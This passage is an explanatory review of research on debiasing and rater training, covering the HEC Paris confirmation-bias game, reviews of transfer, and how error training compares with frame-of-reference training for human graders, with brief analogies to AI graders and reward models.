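The students also had to justify their decisions. Two coders who didn't know which students had been trained counted the reasons for and against racing. Trained students gave fewer reasons to race than untrained students, an average of 1.45 versus 2.07. They gave slightly more reasons to withdraw, 1.23 versus 1.08, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

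Sellier and colleagues conclude that the training worked by reducing the search for supporting evidence. They acknowledge that people may have chosen first and then written down reasons to justify the choice. This is a serious possibility, because the reasons predicted the choices so closely that they may be little more than restatements of them. On a standard measure, training alone accounted for 2.5% of the variation in choices, while a model that also included the two counts of reasons accounted for 89%.

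The coders also rated how much each student used temperature, which was the key to the right answer, and found no significant difference between the groups. Students got the same score whether they used temperature to argue for or against racing, so we can't tell from this rating whether training helped anyone see the pattern.

Training might instead have made the students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but training still affected their choices after adjusting for confidence. But confidence in a decision differs from willingness to take a risk, and the cautious option was also the correct one. The case therefore can't fully answer Arkes's concern, although Sellier and colleagues present the result as evidence against it. Tests of AI graders have the same flaw when the padded or flattering answer is always the wrong one. A second case, in which the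 story favoured withdrawing and the data favoured racing, would show whether trained students weigh evidence better or just take fewer risks.

In their 2024 article, Sellier and colleagues still described the finding as limited to a single field experiment and called for replications in other domains. They suggested the game may have worked because it was engaging, gave intensive practice with personal feedback, or taught a general principle and had players apply it to several kinds of problem. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since every trained student played the same game.

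### How few studies measured transfer

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for every study that had tested whether debiasing lasts or transfers. They screened 52 papers, and 12 met their criteria. All 12 had measured bias at least two weeks after training, but only the experiment at HEC Paris had measured transfer.

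This result is partly due to how Korteling and colleagues defined transfer. They required a change in real behaviour, measured without people's knowledge in a realistic setting unlike the training. They excluded six papers that tested people only on problems similar to the practised ones. The review therefore shows that researchers had rarely tested transfer this strictly, not that training had repeatedly failed such tests.

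The evidence on lasting effects was better but narrow. Eleven of the 12 papers studied games or videos, mostly for the same six biases, and found reductions up to 12 weeks later. Games usually reduced bias more than videos did. Three of the four papers that tested repeated play found that playing twice reduced bias more than playing once. In a study by Clegg and colleagues, the advantage of a second session appeared only after 12 weeks, not right after training.

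In their review, Korteling and colleagues also consider Morewedge and colleagues' results for anchoring meaningless, because the questions used to measure it were so inconsistent with one another. That leaves only one of the two biases on which the game's effect had seemed to last best. The review also covers a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which people who watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. Taking the tests alone apparently reduced bias a little, though less than the games did.

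Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that debiasing training substantially improves real decisions. The first of their two reasons for discounting the experiment at HEC Paris is that only "about 19%" of the students showed transfer, which they consider too few. They misread the figure, which is the relative fall in the share of students who chose to race. The training changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, which makes their point slightly stronger.

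Their second reason is that students may have learned only a narrow trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis whenever they test one. Confirmation bias also affects what people notice and remember, and the trick would not change that. This is a fair limit on what the experiment shows. But a trick that people learn from a detective story and apply to engine failures without a reminder is still useful, and the sceptics had predicted less transfer than that.

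### Newer evidence on training

Newer studies have mostly used problems that fall between a repeat of the practice and a decision people don't know is a test. In *Adieu Bias*, a short training that explained example problems raised French speakers' correct first impressions by 45%, but the test problems had the same structure as the ones in training.

*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training that taught high school students to avoid causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Six months later, trained students were still less prone to the illusion on a test with a different set-up and subject matter from the first. But the underlying task was the same, because both tests required students to learn from a series of cases whether two things were connected.

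Transfer is harder when one course covers many biases. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, compared two kinds of training in 154 people. One covered ten biases and taught people to recognise analogies between situations that produce the same bias, which is close to the method that Milkman and colleagues had found promising. The other taught only definitions and general strategies. Four weeks later, according to Korteling and colleagues, the only improvement was in the analogy group's combined score for four statistical biases, and no single bias had clearly decreased. In the analogy group, 58% said the training on those biases had changed some of their decisions, against 32% of the other group. Such self-reports are weak evidence, especially after a course that told people what they should do.

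A larger review in 2025 covered 53 studies of teaching students about cognitive biases, with 10,941 participants, and found that practice with feedback worked better than explanation alone (University of Queensland, 2025). *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' own account, describes the effects as modest. Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge".

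The students at HEC Paris appeared to overcome confirmation bias. The two results are compatible if the game was unusually effective, since it combined practice with immediate feedback and covered several biases. The true effect on the business case may also have been close to the bottom of its interval, at two or three points instead of 13. Only a replication could distinguish between these explanations.

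Training against social biases has had less success in professional settings. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* reviews 38 studies of decisions such as hiring, sentencing and medical treatment, most of them concerned with gender or race. About two-fifths of the studies tested working professionals or relevant trainees. CREST, a British centre for security research, reports in its summary of the review that anti-bias training may raise awareness or change what people say they believe, but doesn't consistently lead to fairer decisions. Nearly half of the studies tested the approach that Milkman and colleagues had recommended in 2009, which is to change the system in which people make decisions instead of trying to change the people.

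## What happened when human graders were trained to avoid rating errors?

Managers who rate employees, examiners who mark essays and interviewers who score candidates do much the same job as an AI grader. They all turn a performance into a number, and their numbers can be systematically biased. For decades, industrial psychologists tried to correct this by teaching raters to recognise common errors. In 1948, Bittner simply defined the errors and told raters to avoid them. Later courses added videos, practice and feedback. The errors became rarer, but when researchers eventually checked the accuracy of the ratings, they mostly found that it had not improved.

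### Leniency and halo

Leniency means giving scores that are too high throughout. On a seven-point scale, a lenient rater might score three employees like this:

| Employee | Deserved score | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 |

Halo means letting one good trait lift the scores for everything else. Here, a rater likes the way an employee treats customers:

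| Quality | Deserved score | Rater with halo |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness to customers | 7 | 7 |
| Care with paperwork | 3 | 6 |
| Punctuality | 4 | 6 |

In a real workplace nobody knows the values in the middle column, so researchers usually looked for these errors in the pattern of scores. They took a high average as a sign of leniency, and similar scores across an employee's qualities as a sign of halo. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined and calculated the errors inconsistently.

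### A workshop with lasting effects

*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) describes one of the most successful courses. The researchers randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a nine-hour workshop, a group discussion or no training. In the workshop, managers watched videos of job interviews, rated the candidates, and got feedback on their errors.

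Six months later, all the managers rated new candidates on video. Each test had two versions that differed in something that should not affect the rating, and half of each group saw each version. For example, to test for halo, the managers read a file about a candidate that was either very favourable or very unfavourable but didn't mention education. They then all watched the same interview about the candidate's education and rated it. The table shows average ratings on a nine-point scale.

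| What differed between the versions | No training | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Previous candidate was strong or weak | 3.0 and 6.5 | 5.8 and 5.9 |
| File was unfavourable or favourable | 6.8 and 8.4 | 8.1 and 8.5 |
| Candidate's background was disadvantaged or middle-class | 3.4 and 5.9 | 3.7 and 4.7 |

None of the gaps in the workshop group was statistically significant, but with only ten managers per version, the one-point gap in the last row could still reflect a bias as large as the untrained group's.

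These tests work like counterfactual pairs, so a gap between the versions' ratings is an error. But Latham and colleagues did not compare the ratings with expert scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained managers were better at telling good candidates from bad ones.

### Fewer errors, less accurate ratings

In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) adapted this kind of workshop for students, who rated videos of actors doing two jobs. The training reduced halo, as measured from the pattern of scores, but did not improve accuracy.

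A year later, Bernardin and Pence got a worse result in an experiment described in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990). One group of undergraduates learned to avoid leniency and halo, a second discussed what good and bad performance of the job looks like, and a third had no training. Accuracy was the average distance between a student's ratings and target scores from a separate group of people. Error training reduced leniency and halo, as intended, but students who received it were less accurate than those with no training.

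Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught a new response set, a habit of producing a certain pattern of scores. The students learned that good ratings have a lower average and vary more from one quality to the next, but they did not learn how to tell good work from bad.

Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 for three qualities, and an untrained rater gives 6, 6 and 6, which is off by a third of a point on average. After being warned against high, uniform scores, the same rater gives 6, 4 and 3. These scores are lower and more varied, so both errors appear to have shrunk, but the ratings are now off by 1.3 points on average. Corrective pairs can cause a similar overcorrection in reward models.

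A high average rating can be correct because companies try to hire good people and weak employees often leave. Similar scores on different qualities can also be correct, because those qualities can be correlated. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983), experts gave one manager between 1.5 and 3.6 out of 7 on all seven qualities. A rater who spread those scores out to avoid halo would have made them less accurate.

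The usual measures of rating errors are a poor guide to accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between these measures and accuracy.

The evidence that error training makes ratings worse is less consistent. Hedge and Kavanagh also found a loss of accuracy in 1988, but Borman found no change and Pulakos found a gain on one of two measures. Bernardin and Pence's result shows that error training can reduce accuracy, but not that it usually does.

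### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what each score means. Raters first discuss the job and what it requires. They then read descriptions of an outstanding, an average and an unsatisfactory employee, score each one and justify their scores. The trainer reveals the correct scores, explains them, and discusses any differences.

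Pulakos compared error training with an early form of accuracy training. She randomly assigned 108 students to one of the two, a combination of both, or no training. Each course took 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos. In the error course, the trainer discussed the students' ratings in terms of halo, leniency and similar errors. In the accuracy course, the students studied examples of behaviour for each score and learned how close their ratings were to the correct ones.

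The students then rated six videos of managers talking to a problem employee, scoring five qualities on a seven-point scale. The average ratings of 14 experts served as the true scores. In the table, leniency is the difference between the students' average rating and the experts'. Halo is how much more strongly the students' scores for different qualities were correlated than the experts' scores, on a transformed scale where zero is ideal.

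| Training | Distance from experts' scores | Correlation with experts' scores | Leniency | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 | 0.50 |
| Error | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Error training removed nearly all the halo, but the ratings did not move significantly closer to the experts' scores. Accuracy training left most of the halo in place but brought the ratings 31% closer to the experts' scores. It also eliminated leniency, which error training had not reduced.

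Adding error training to accuracy training lowered the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' scores. Several students in the combined group said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid errors, even when they would have preferred more uniform scores. This fits the response-set explanation, but the combined course also covered twice as much information in the same 90 minutes, so some students may just have learned less of it.

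Accuracy training significantly improved ratings on only three of the five qualities. Pulakos suggests that the scale described those three more concretely. For example, a top score for developing the employee required specific steps such as setting dates to review progress, whereas one for building rapport required the manager to discuss problems in a "warm and supportive manner", which is harder to recognise. She had dropped two other qualities after a trial run because students couldn't learn all seven in 90 minutes.

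### How much training it took

Early frame-of-reference courses were short and used very few scored examples. The table combines Pulakos's experiment with four others that Stamoulis describes, including the discussion group in the Bernardin and Pence study.

| Study | Length | Scored practice examples | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardin and Pence (1980) | 45 minutes | 0 | None |
| Pulakos (1983) | 90 minutes | 2 | Improved |
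| McIntyre, Smith and Hassett (1984) | 30 minutes | 1 | Improved |
| Athey and McIntyre (1987) | 30 minutes | 1 | Improved |
| Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) | 2 days | 2 | Improved slightly |

The only course without scored examples was also the only one that didn't help. That suggests examples matter, but the courses differed in other ways, and none of the experiments varied the number of examples alone. Stamoulis also points out that some experiments gave practice and feedback only to the frame-of-reference group, or trained that group for longer. Pulakos's experiment avoided both problems.

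Bernardin and Buckley expected the training to help mainly people with unusual standards. If so, an organisation could save time by training only them. Stamoulis tested their prediction and found that accuracy improved, but not significantly more for people with unusual standards than for others.

Two meta-analyses pooled many studies to estimate how much training improves raters' accuracy on average. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, estimated an improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included over four times as many studies and estimated 0.50. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second.

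Roch and colleagues also found that the size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the two measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores. Adding two points to every rating leaves this correlation unchanged, so it can't detect leniency. A large gain on this measure means that raters got better at ordering people, but their scores may still have been too high or too low overall.

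Not every trial found a benefit. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on how well the assessment tools worked.

Training on one scoring form may also transfer poorly to another. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that raters agreed with one another more when their training matched the form they later used.

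### A month after training

Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested whether the benefit lasts. They had 85 students rate an office worker on video before training, just after it and a month later. The courses took 2 to 13 hours.

After the course on rating errors, students' scores on a test about biases rose from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, and were still 7.4 a month later. But their ratings of the office worker's job performance did not become more accurate. On a nine-point scale, their ratings differed from the experts' score by an average of 0.7 points before training and 0.8 at both later tests.

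For students who had frame-of-reference training, the distance fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2 a month later. The untrained group stayed at 0.8 or 0.9, so repeating the task doesn't explain the improvement. But the researchers grouped people by when they were available, and everyone rated the same worker's performance three times, with the scenes in a different order. The students may have remembered how to score this worker without getting better at scoring others.

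In a second study, with 42 employees of various organisations, the distance fell from 1.0 to 0.6 after frame-of-reference training and stayed there for a month, but only a longer course combining all the methods was significantly better than no training.

### Examiners whose severity changes

Some exam markers are consistently harsher than others, and training doesn't correct this permanently. Lumley and McNamara (1995) compared three rounds of marking of a spoken English test over 20 months and found that markers' severity changed significantly.

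Graders may not improve steadily during training either. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) links how essay graders develop to a U-shaped learning curve, in which performance gets worse before it improves. A check after the first few essays could therefore make a useful course look harmful.

One solution is to train raters until they reach a set standard, however many examples that takes. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, anaesthetists learned to rate other doctors in simulated emergencies. They took a two-day course, and to train and test them, the researchers had 24 videos with agreed scores. Mentors then worked one-on-one with each rater until the rater's scores matched the agreed scores exactly on one measure and were within a point on another.

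Exam boards can also accept that markers differ and adjust the scores afterwards. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model for this purpose, estimates each marker's severity separately from the candidates' ability:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = B - D - C - F_k$$

*P*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a candidate gets score *k*, and *P*<sub>k−1</sub> is the chance of the score just below. *B* is the candidate's ability, *D* the difficulty of the task, *C* the marker's severity, and *F*<sub>k</sub> the difficulty of moving up to score *k*. Suppose *B* − *D* − *F*<sub>k</sub> is 1. If the candidate gets either *k* or *k*−1, a lenient marker with a severity of −0.5 gives the higher score 82% of the time, and a harsh marker with a severity of +0.5 gives it 62% of the time. Once the model has estimated both severities, it can remove the difference from the candidates' results.

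Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou used this model to study how experience and missed rating sessions affect raters' severity on a Finnish speaking test. Their data covered 104 raters and 59,899 candidates from 2009 to 2019.

When a marker's severity changes, exam boards have to estimate it again, as developers do after updating an AI grader. The model used for these estimates also compares markers only with one another, so it can't detect leniency that they all share.

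### When experts supply the true scores

Frame-of-reference training has a similar limit. Raters learn the experts' standard, and researchers then measure accuracy as closeness to the experts' scores. If the experts overrate confident speakers by one point and the trainees judge them correctly, the training will teach the trainees to add the extra point, and researchers will record this new error as an improvement in accuracy.

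The experts' agreement is weak evidence that their score is right, because the procedure was designed to produce a consensus. In the study by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, three experts first rated the office worker separately. The researchers then removed the less popular answers from the scale, had the experts rate the worker again, and asked them to discuss the remaining options until they agreed.

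Pulakos's true scores had a better check. The videos' creators chose a target score for each quality before writing the scripts, and the experts' average ratings closely matched those targets. The experts also studied the scripts before rating the videos, so they had more information than the students. But the targets reflect the creators' ideas about good management, and nobody tested whether managers with high scores got better results from their employees.

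*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed, although their scores showed signs of leniency and halo. According to the review, such agreement may reflect a shared bias. It could also mean that most of the staff were good at their jobs. To find out which, researchers would need evidence that doesn't come from raters, such as records of medication errors.
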